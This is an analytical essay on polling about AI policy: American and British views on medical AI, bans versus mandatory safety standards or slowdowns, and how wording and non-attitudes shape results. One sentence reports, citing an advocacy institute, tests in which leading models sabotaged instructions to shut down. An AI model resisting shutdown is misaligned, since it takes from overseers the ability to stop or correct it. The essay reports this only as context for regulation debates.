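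People can also admire a technology without wanting it for themselves. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* found that majorities of those who had heard of AI surgical robots considered them a major medical advance. Some of the people who told Quinnipiac in 2025 that AI would do more good than harm for medical advances may likewise not want it used in their own care.

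In June 2026, more than three years later, 60% again said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). The phrase "relied on" may suggest a doctor who does whatever the computer recommends.

In 2025, Pew asked respondents to imagine a milder case, in which a doctor gave them a promising treatment and they later learned that AI had recommended it. Of those surveyed, 45% would feel worse about what the doctor had told them, 13% would feel better and 41% would not change their views. A slim majority therefore wouldn't mind the AI's role when a doctor had examined them and passed on its advice. Some of the 45% may have objected to the doctor not telling them about the AI sooner.

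Two headlines from the fall of 2026 show how much the description of the doctor's role affects public comfort with AI in medicine. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported that one in four Americans is comfortable with their doctor using AI. Six weeks later, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported that most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their care as long as human oversight remains.

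The best test of how oversight affects support is a British survey by the Health Foundation. It asked people whether they would be happy for the NHS to use AI in six ways, telling half of them that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody was meant to. With a check, 50% would be happy for AI to choose their medicine or course of treatment and 35% would not. Without one, support was much lower, and the difference was largest for diagnosis and treatment. The scenarios were otherwise the same, so the missing check is the most likely explanation.

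British support for medical AI in general also depends on how pollsters describe it. In the same survey, 54% supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and 33% did not. Six months later, King's Health Partners found that 37% supported and 38% opposed using AI in clinical decision-making. "Clinical decision-making" puts the AI closer to the final decision, and the surveys used different online panels, so the lower figure doesn't prove that support fell.

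In the King's poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most opposed age group, at 49%, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Opposition was 46% among women and 30% among men. Women and people under 25 also tended to be less positive about AI in health care in the Health Foundation survey. NHS staff were much more favorable than the public, with 80% supporting AI in patient care.

### Disclosure, control and insurance claims

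Most Americans want to know when a doctor is using AI. In June 2026, 72% considered it extremely or very important that their provider tell them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*. The share who wanted to be told was 81% for scans and for diagnosis, 72% for taking notes during an appointment and 56% for scheduling one.

Wanting to be told about the use of AI doesn't show whether patients support or oppose it, since some would use the information to refuse and others would just like to know. Pew's questions about control are more informative. Among respondents, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether their provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. In a King's Health Partners survey of British adults, 58% to 63% said the NHS should inform patients in advance and let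 them opt out for each of four uses, including reading X-rays and test results.

Most of these people had not knowingly experienced what they were judging. Only 16% of the Americans said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know. British adults guessed on average that 39% of family doctors use AI in clinical decisions, but the true figure is 8%. Their views could change with experience, but these surveys don't show in which direction.

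The June 2026 survey is among the better-sampled ones. Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, reports a margin of error of ±1.8 points and an 86% response rate among the panelists Pew invited. But the cumulative response rate, which also accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, is 3%. Even a well-run probability sample therefore depends on weighting to compensate for people who didn't respond.

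AI is also unpopular in health insurance. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 23% of adults said they would be comfortable with AI screening claims, and 71% said they would not. Only 15% of Democrats were comfortable. Comfort was nearly as low for AI screening loan applications (27%) and job applications (30%), which suggests that people dislike having software decide whether they get something they need, and that their objection may have little to do with medicine.

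If lawmakers exempted "medical AI" or "AI in health care" from a ban, the exemption could cover software that approves or denies insurance claims, even though few people want it. Exempting only diagnosis, treatment and drug research would exclude that software.

### Changes since 2022

Americans have become more worried about AI in general, but their views of medical AI have changed less. Pew found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 50% in June 2025. Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, reports in *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) that the share of Americans who saw "tremendous potential" in AI to improve their lives fell from about 52% in 2020 to 43% in 2026. The share who saw significant risks to their quality of life rose from about 33% to 49%.

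The share of people uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI stayed at 60%, but fewer now expect AI to make the relationship between patients and providers worse. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Fast Stats* reports that 57% expected this in December 2022. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, puts the figure at 47% in June 2026, with 10% expecting the relationship to improve.

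British support for AI in patient care has also been steady, with the Health Foundation finding 54% in favour in both 2024 and 2025. Over the same year, support for administrative uses rose from 61% to 66%, and the share expecting AI to improve the quality of care rose from 33% to 38%. This optimism grew mainly among people in managerial and professional households. People who depend on casual work or state benefits were more likely to expect AI to make care worse (28%) than better (22%).

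These trends support the claim that voters distinguish between kinds of AI. If a general dislike of AI determined every answer, discomfort with medical AI should have risen along with other concerns about AI. The Quinnipiac polls may be an exception, but the change in wording makes that impossible to confirm.

### How strong the support is

Few people strongly support medical AI. In the King's Health Partners poll, 8% strongly supported AI in clinical decision-making and 15% strongly opposed it. Developing new medicines was the use with the clearest majority support, but even there, fewer than a third of Americans wanted AI to play a big role.

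People also attach conditions to their support, even if meeting them means waiting longer. In a Health Foundation poll on AI in health care, 72% said plenty of evidence that the tools work mattered more than getting them quickly, and 70% said a human check mattered more than the fastest possible test results. In the King's poll, 76% wanted officials to approve and regulate AI tools used in patient care even if this slowed their adoption. Many people seem to want proof of safety before anyone goes ahead with medical AI, as 34% of Americans did for superhuman AI in 2025.

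The public therefore strongly supports AI in medicine only when it assists researchers, or helps a doctor read scans while leaving the doctor in charge. People are divided on using AI to choose treatments, even when a doctor checks its choice, and most Americans are uncomfortable with a provider who relies on it. An AI doctor that worked alone, like the expert-level AI in the Future of Life Institute's survey, would have very little support.

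In this limited sense, a majority does want AI in medicine. But a medical exemption from a ban would matter most for drug research with very large models, and Pew's question about new medicines didn't mention the size or type of AI. The 66% who gave AI a role could have been thinking of anything from a small program that predicts protein shapes to a model that a ban would forbid.

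## The case that voters want AI regulated and slowed, and not banned

In the King's Health Partners poll, most British adults were willing to wait longer for medical AI if officials approved and regulated it first. Many American voters seem to want something similar for AI as a whole. When pollsters offer them binding safety rules or slower development, most choose one over a ban. They choose the ban mainly when the only other option is to leave AI companies alone.

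The best evidence that voters want AI regulated and slowed, but not banned, is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters. The institute wrote the questionnaire and published the wording of every question, so anyone can check which options respondents had.

### A ban, standards or no rules

The institute described three policies and asked respondents to choose between them two at a time. Under "no regulation", developers would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under the ban, building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved it safe. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to prevent people from making bioweapons with AI and to prevent AI from evading human control.

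Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute interprets that last result as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

The institute's figures support its reading. It reports the full sample for all three questions, so the same people apparently answered each one. If so, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards (63% minus 21%), which makes a ban the second choice for much of the electorate. At least 44% preferred standards to both of the other policies (78% plus 66%, minus 100%).

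The descriptions of the options favored standards, though. "No regulation" came with a rule that users bear all the responsibility, which some people may have disliked more than the lack of safety requirements. Respondents read that guardrails would address the extreme risks, which made standards sound effective, but they read nothing about the rules' drawbacks. None of these three questions, as worded in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), includes an argument against standards, although the institute says that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached.

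When other questions in the survey included objections, support for regulation was lower but still a majority. After reading that pre-release safety tests could slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71% supported a bill requiring them and 13% opposed it. A formal review of advanced models had 65% support, and government testing for national security risks had 59%. The smallest majority, 55%, supported working with other countries on shared safety standards after reading that such agreements could hold America back while China carried on.

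An earlier poll also found a preference for standards. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% of respondents preferred mandatory safety and security measures when presented with four broad approaches.

### How the same voters produced 82% and 21%

In the June 2026 survey, 82% also agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them, and 8% disagreed. But when asked to choose between standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 21% chose the ban.

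| What companies could not build | Until | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than humans | Companies show they can control it | None (agree or disagree) | 82% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Research proves it safe | Mandatory standards | 21% |

The effect of the alternative is the easiest to measure, because the last two questions described the ban in almost identical words and differed mainly in the policy set against it. (The ban also moved from second option to first, which probably mattered little.) Support for the ban fell by 42 points between those questions, about two-thirds of the 61-point gap between 82% and 21%.

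The other 19 points are harder to explain, because several things changed at once between the first question and the second. One change was the format, which let respondents who had never thought about the subject just agree with a statement. Disagreeing would have meant letting companies build AI that they could not show they controlled. The order of the questions may also have raised agreement, because the institute had just asked people whether there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it becomes more powerful, and 84% had agreed that there is.

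Two other questions suggest that making people choose between policies does not by itself reduce support for a restriction. When the institute asked people to support or oppose a formal safety review, with an argument on each side, 65% supported it. When it asked them to choose between required and voluntary reviews, 65% chose required ones. The proposals were not identical, but the match suggests that the 82% was high partly because the statement came with no objection, and not only because people could agree with it instead of choosing between policies.

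The kind of AI that companies would be banned from building also changed. AI "smarter than humans" sounds like a future technology, while AI more powerful than what existed in June 2026 would include the next upgrade to an ordinary chatbot. The ban had no exception for medicine, so read literally, it could also have stopped work on better programs for reading scans or designing drugs. A voter could easily reject this ban and still want superhuman AI prohibited.

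The statement's restriction also applied until companies demonstrated that they could control the systems, while the ban would have applied until researchers proved that the systems would be safe. Proving safety is a broader demand, since people can misuse a system that its developer fully controls. The ban would also have made building such systems illegal, and someone could agree that companies "should not" do something without wanting a law against it.

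Randomly splitting the sample could have separated these effects. The most useful split would have asked half the respondents to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on superhuman AI, and the other half to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI. The institute asked only the second question, so its survey shows that most voters reject a freeze on AI progress when they can have standards instead, but not how many would reject a ban limited to superhuman AI.

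The question format also affects how united the parties look. Among Democrats, 84% agreed with the statement about smarter-than-human AI, as did 83% of Republicans. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. When the alternative was standards, support for the ban fell to 26% among Democrats and 18% among Republicans.

### The same pattern with data centers

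The institute ran a similar comparison on whether companies should be allowed to build data centers, the large computing facilities that AI depends on, in respondents' own communities. The ban was worded the same way both times, but the alternative changed. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep data centers out and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was a data center whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, 38% chose to keep them out and 47% chose to allow them.

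The ban on data centers lost a third of its supporters when the alternative improved, while the ban on more powerful AI lost two-thirds. One likely reason is that the AI rules did nothing about noise, electricity or water use, so people who objected to data centers on those grounds had no reason to change their answer. A ban can therefore keep much of its support against a regulated alternative when people object to the very thing it would prohibit. Fewer voters seem to object in that way to AI becoming more powerful.

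The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* overstates these results. The press release says that a data center with guardrails draws "majority support", but the figure is 47%. It also says that more than 70% of people in each party would accept a data center with guardrails. That figure comes from a question in which both options allowed the data center to be built, so people who wanted none could only say they were not sure. When respondents could choose a ban, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, and Republicans preferred the regulated data center by 54% to 29%.

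A pollster can exaggerate support for regulation, just as for a ban, by leaving out the option that many people would have preferred.

### Polls that let people choose a slower pace

The AI Policy Institute survey had no option for slowing AI down. Quinnipiac University included one in September 2026, when it asked adults which of four opinions about what American AI companies should do came closest to their own. Forty-seven percent said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion.

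More than three-quarters of adults therefore wanted companies to slow down or stop, but most of them wanted a slowdown. Only 30% chose stopping, even though the survey came at a time of public warnings about rogue AI agents and 38% of the same sample were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. So at least a fifth of the very concerned must have preferred something else.

One possible explanation is that 52% of the poll's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Supporters of a ban mostly stress the danger that nobody will be able to control superhuman AI, but someone who worries mainly about criminals or hostile governments may think that safeguards and limits on access are enough.

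Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Civita (2026) reports in *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. Both questions mentioned a downside of regulation, at least in general terms, and support was still higher than for most proposals in the AI Policy Institute survey.

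CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Respondents were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it would take jobs. Hope for those advances may be one reason they want AI slowed and not stopped.

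*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This is good evidence that competition with China, a common argument against restraint, does not persuade most voters. The poll can't show whether the eight in ten would prefer standards or a ban, because both count as careful.

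Questions about the speed of AI have the same limitation, because people who want AI stopped and people who want it to move a little more slowly would all say it is moving too fast. Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. In a poll taken about four months earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

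Most people in the AP-NORC poll still saw some value in progress. About half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation in its approach to AI, and about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so if the two shares are close to 50% and 80%, at least three in ten must have given both goals high priority.

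Polls with different kinds of samples disagree about which age groups are the most worried. In the AI Policy Institute's opt-in sample, concern about AI rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. YouGov likewise found older people less likely to think the pace was about right. But in Fox News's random sample of registered voters, people under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to want a slower pace. AP-NORC's probability-based panel also showed more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. Young people who sign up for online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. Cautious views were still more common overall in all four polls, so the disagreement affects claims about young voters more than the main result.

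### Who would write the rules

People who want AI regulated don't necessarily agree on who should regulate it. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Only 24% chose Congress, which would have to pass either national standards or a national ban.

Voters disagree mostly about which part of government should act. In the Fox News poll, a total of 61% chose the states, Congress or the president to oversee AI. Similarly, 62% in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred standards led by the federal government, while 24% preferred standards led by companies. Getting similar results from an opt-in panel and a random sample makes the finding more convincing, although Fox News' figure includes the states and the institute's doesn't.

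Distrust of AI companies helps explain why voters want regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Labow reports that 39% of adults also thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. Voters seem to want independent rules without a clear idea of who could enforce them. A conditional ban would face the same problem, because somebody would have to decide when developers had met its conditions.

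### The reply from people who favor a ban

Supporters of a ban can object that none of these questions offered the policy they want. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which could describe models already in use. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's question applied to everything more powerful than current AI. A voter who wants companies to slow ordinary AI development and never build superhuman AI could consistently answer "slow down". When the Future of Life Institute asked specifically about superhuman AI, 64% wanted it held back or never built, though that question had no option for mandatory standards.

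People may also support both regulation and a halt when a pollster doesn't make them choose. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), respondents judged several approaches separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. They may see a pause as the first step toward regulation, or they may like anything that restrains AI companies.

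The ban's supporters can also point to the 63% who chose it over no regulation. A voter who prefers standards but would take a ban over no regulation has good reason to back the ban if Congress won't pass standards. Verasight's 2025 question fits this reading, because the pause that 67% favored would have lasted only until stronger regulations were in place. But such a voter would stop supporting the ban once adequate standards became law. The institute's result is therefore weak support for a permanent prohibition like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill.

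A more serious objection is that strict standards, though more popular than a ban, could amount to one. The standards in the AI Policy Institute survey would require companies to build in guardrails against advanced AI evading human control. The institute's own report says that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem, and it cites tests in which leading models sabotaged instructions to shut down. If a law required proof that the guardrails work, and nobody could supply it for superhuman AI, companies could not legally build superhuman AI until somebody could.

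Whether this argument succeeds depends on what happens to a company that can't comply, which the question didn't specify. Regulators might block the system, or they might accept whatever safety measures the company had and let it continue. Most respondents probably assumed that development would continue in some form, because they rejected the other option, a ban with its own safety test, by three to one. If they had considered the two policies equivalent, the result should have been much closer.

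When the rules apply also matters. In another question, the institute compared an AI safety review to the way officials review new drugs before they go on the market, and respondents preferred a formal review to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. A drug company can make and test a drug before approval but can't sell it. Under similar rules, an AI company could build a superhuman system in its laboratory before the review. Supporters of a ban would consider that review too late, because they fear losing control of the system as soon as it exists.

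The 82% result supports them on that point, because the statement was about building smarter-than-human AI and not just releasing it. Since 66% of the same voters chose standards over a ban on more powerful AI, at least 48% must have given both answers. These voters may be inconsistent, or may have agreed with the statement without much thought. But their answers are also consistent with a policy of mandatory standards for AI in general and a conditional ban on AI smarter than humans.

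## The case that the answers are too weak to guide policy

Some voters say companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI, then choose safety standards over a ban on more powerful AI. The simpler explanation, according to skeptics, is that many of these voters had no view on either policy until a pollster asked, though the answers may reflect a consistent policy.

People who hold this view argue that most of the public hasn't thought about superhuman AI, and that many people with no opinion on a subject will still answer a question about it. Such answers, which survey researchers call non-attitudes, depend heavily on the wording of the question, the questions before it and any explanation that comes with it. They conclude that the percentages don't measure a settled public demand and that lawmakers shouldn't treat them as one.

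### How much people have thought about superhuman AI

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, only about half of adults had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with any frequency, and superhuman AI is a small part of that subject. Fewer people had firm views in June 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 American adults about developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Of the respondents, 31% supported developing such machines, 27% opposed it, and about 42% took neither side.

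Americans have since had much more contact with AI. The Future of Life Institute survey found that 46% used AI tools at least weekly by 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53% of the 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. But people can use a chatbot every day without forming a view on whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

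A better reply is that people can apply values they already hold to a new subject. Someone who has never thought about superhuman AI may have firm views on whether companies should take risks with other people's lives, and can base an answer on those views. This would explain why people who know little about AI can agree on caution, though such values wouldn't help them choose between a ban, a license and a safety test.

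### Answers from people who have no opinion

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) relies mainly on repeated interviews with the same Americans over two years. According to a summary on adambrown.info, only 13 out of 20 people took the same side of an issue in successive interviews, compared with the 10 out of 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin each time. Converse concluded that most of the changes were random and that few people had changed their minds.

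George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested the idea more directly by inventing a law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975. They asked local residents whether they agreed that Congress should repeal it, and about a third gave an opinion.

Something similar may have happened in an early American poll on AI that the Future of Life Institute wrote up. In that poll, 21% of respondents had heard nothing about AI and 27% not much, but only 15% were unsure whether they supported regulating it. So at least 33% of respondents had an opinion on regulating something they had heard little or nothing about.

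Bishop's result also allows a rough test of how much non-attitudes could matter. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 69% agreed with a prohibition on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. If a third of all respondents had made up their answers on the spot, and every one of them had agreed, then only 36% of all respondents would really have agreed. In this extreme case, a prohibition would no longer have majority support, but supporters would still outnumber opponents four to one.

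Most of these polls also let people say they weren't sure, which should reduce the number of made-up answers. More people seem to choose that option when the question is harder. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 76% thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 12% were unsure. When asked to choose between more government oversight and faster progress, 54% chose oversight and 23% were unsure. Some people who readily support requiring proof of safety may be less certain once they have to give something up for it.

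### Wording, question order and sponsors

In an experiment by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a comparable group given the opposite statement, 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. At least 17% would apparently have agreed with either statement, a clear case of acquiescence.

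They also showed that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In 1980, 55% of Americans said the United States should let in reporters from communist countries when they were asked about this first. The share was 75% among people who had just been asked whether communist countries should let in American reporters. The earlier question probably made them think about fairness.

The political scientist John Zaller explained such results by proposing that people pick up many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer a question from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. Zaller and Stanley Feldman pointed to a 1980 study that asked people the same policy questions twice, six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

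Attitudes to AI fit this account well. Eom and colleagues found that 69.5% of adults thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have held both views, which are compatible. But someone who holds both might support or oppose a ban depending on which outcome a pollster had just mentioned.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, is a particular problem for the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, in which some people both supported and opposed the same regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages several of the survey's agree/disagree items into two scores. The score for slowing AI down includes a reversed item ("I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development"), so a person who agrees with everything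 gets a lower score on that item. The score for banning advanced AI averages three statements that all begin "I support", so nothing offsets the tendency to agree.

Still, people don't agree with every statement hostile to AI. Eom and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed, 26.5% agreed and 24% did neither. If acquiescence alone were strong enough to produce a 69% majority, far more people should have agreed with this statement.

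A sponsor can affect results because respondents who know who is paying may try to please it, and because it chooses the wording, the order and the answer options. The second effect probably matters more in online polls, where respondents often don't know who the sponsor is. In the AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development. At around the same time, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on AI research and estimated that 51% would support it, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Support was also lower than in YouGov's poll, and Rethink Priorities suggested that more neutral framing explained that difference.

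The AIMS and Rethink Priorities surveys used different questions and samples, which differed in several ways, so the 18-point gap between their results isn't a measure of bias. The gap does show how much a sponsor's ordinary choices might matter, even if nobody is trying to mislead. In both surveys, though, supporters of a pause clearly outnumbered opponents.

### Experiments on pausing AI

Randomly splitting one sample avoids the problems of comparing different organizations' polls. YouGov did this in April 2023, after critics complained about an earlier poll of 20,810 adults. That poll described technology leaders' open letter calling for a six-month pause and quoted their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", but it left out opposing arguments.

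For the new poll, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. The first asked only about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The second repeated the original wording. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has enormous social and economic benefits.

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
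|---|---|---|
| Earlier poll: letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| New poll: no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| New poll: letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| New poll: letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, chance alone could produce a seven-point gap between two versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It does rule out that support for a pause depended on hearing only one side.

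The same wording got 69% support in the earlier poll and 61% in the new one, a bigger drop than chance is likely to explain. YouGov ran the earlier poll soon after the letter came out and surveyed all adults instead of only citizens. Respondents to the new poll also answered a series of questions about human extinction before the one about the pause. The circumstances of the poll therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the arguments in the question.

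All three versions offered a pause and no rival policy, which may be why support moved so little. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, changing the alternative cut support for a ban from 63% to 21%. Voters may be swayed more by a policy they like better than by a critic's argument.

### Experiments on fear of extinction

YouGov also tested whether question order had inflated fear of extinction. In the earlier poll, questions about AI surpassing human intelligence and about the pause came first, and 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was still 46% in the new poll, which moved the pause question to the end, dropped the one about intelligence and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction.

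This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. In the new poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but only 43% had said they were concerned about humanity ending. At least 23% were therefore concerned about one cause of extinction but not about extinction itself. YouGov suggested that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that people can say they are concerned without being very worried.

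Other researchers have tested whether reading about AI changes people's views. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that information about the dangers of an AI arms race slightly reduced support for American investment in military AI. A message about AI's threat to humanity had no detectable effect on the policies people preferred. They also tested three versions of a statement that AI, robots or both need careful management. More than eight in ten people agreed, and the differences between versions were too small to tell apart from chance.

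More recent experiments have found that warnings can change beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale, roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

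Longer texts may change opinions more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading a packet of articles. Most read neutral articles about AI, some of which described AI systems in human terms, but that wording made little or no difference. Another 97 people read excerpts warning of severe, large-scale dangers, and afterward they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, the results were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not.

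That figure measures how certain the change is, not how large. Hou and colleagues also found no clear evidence either way on whether the warnings changed people's fear of losing control of AI, the fear that matters most to supporters of a ban. People answered again right after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

A live event had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates the most. The audience was unusual, since its members had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50% before the event.

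Skeptics can fairly conclude from these experiments that some beliefs about AI's dangers change within minutes or hours, but there is much weaker evidence that views on policy do. In the experiment that directly tested support for a pause, adding arguments had almost no effect, and the messages in the 2018 survey had at most a slight effect on what people wanted the government to do.

### The briefing in the Future of Life Institute survey

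Respondents in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey also read a definition of superhuman AI before they answered, with six examples of what it could do. Parts of it could easily have alarmed them. They read that such AI could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", for instance in a military campaign, and could design even better AI systems. They also read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

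Other parts of the briefing on superhuman AI could have made people more favorable. Respondents read about scientific discoveries far beyond what humans could achieve, new technologies, and solutions to problems that people have struggled with for centuries. The briefing ended with the "enormous benefits" that proponents expect and the "extreme risks" that critics warn of. The briefing on expert-level AI used milder terms, "many benefits" and "significant risks", so the stronger language may explain some of the extra caution about superhuman AI.

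All respondents apparently read the same briefing, so nobody can tell from the survey what they would have said without it. They didn't simply repeat it, though, since few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, a view the briefing attributed to many researchers. The briefing could have moved the 64% by several points in either direction, but the similar AIMS result makes it unlikely that the briefing created the majority.

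### Support for policies that conflict

Skeptics can find better evidence in the same survey's separate ratings of approaches to developing advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute reports 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, 64% for an immediate pause, and about 73% for rules like those for pharmaceuticals. Respondents could consistently support both regulation and a pause, because the pause could come first.

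Support for regulation like that for software is harder to reconcile with the other answers. This approach was the third most popular, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% supported it, and at least 37% supported both it and the pharmaceutical model. A drug company has to test a product extensively and get approval before selling it, while a software company can usually release a product without approval. Unless the question described software rules as stricter than they usually are, more than a third of adults endorsed two quite different systems.

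Unrestricted development conflicts with both heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Among the people who knew least about what AI can already do, 39% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation and an immediate pause were that group's two most popular approaches. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, and heavy regulation was again the most popular approach. Those two shares must add up to more than 100%, so some AI workers supported both.

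The low-knowledge group also answered differently when they had to pick one position. Only 23% wanted superhuman AI developed quickly or through normal business processes, so at least 16% of the group supported unrestricted development of advanced AI in another question but chose neither of these options. Some may have had weaker AI in mind when they answered the question about advanced AI, but the same comparison for expert-level AI gives at least 18%.

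These people had little effect on the national result. The low-knowledge group was 15% of adults, and at least 16% of that group gave apparently conflicting answers, which is between 2% and 3% of the whole sample. The true number could be higher because the published figures imply only a minimum. The overlap between the pharmaceutical and software models matters more, because it must include many people who knew more about AI.

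A defender of the survey could reply, probably correctly, that respondents were approving of regulation in general and didn't mean to write a law. But then the 64% who supported a pause may also have been approving of caution in general, and it would be inconsistent to treat only the pause as a precise instruction.

### Whether knowing more changes the answer

In this survey, 72% of people who scored high on the quiz about AI's abilities supported holding superhuman AI back, compared with 49% of those who scored low. If the overall majority came mainly from people with no real opinion, support should have been lower among those who knew more. The 23-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is roughly seven points before weighting, with about 480 people in the high group and 300 in the low group.

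Leaving out the low scorers would raise the headline figure from 64% to about 66%, so the least informed people made the majority slightly smaller rather than producing it.

For each of six risks of superhuman AI, between 48% and 52% of low scorers called it a good reason not to develop the technology. The share was almost the same for human extinction as for changes to society and values. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason, and 66% said this about changes to society and values. The low scorers' answers look much more like non-attitudes than the high scorers' do.

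Age may explain part of the pattern. Among the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older, while 36% of the low scorers were under 35, and older people in the survey were generally more cautious. The published results don't separate the effect of age from that of knowledge. The quiz may also favor people who already fear stronger AI.

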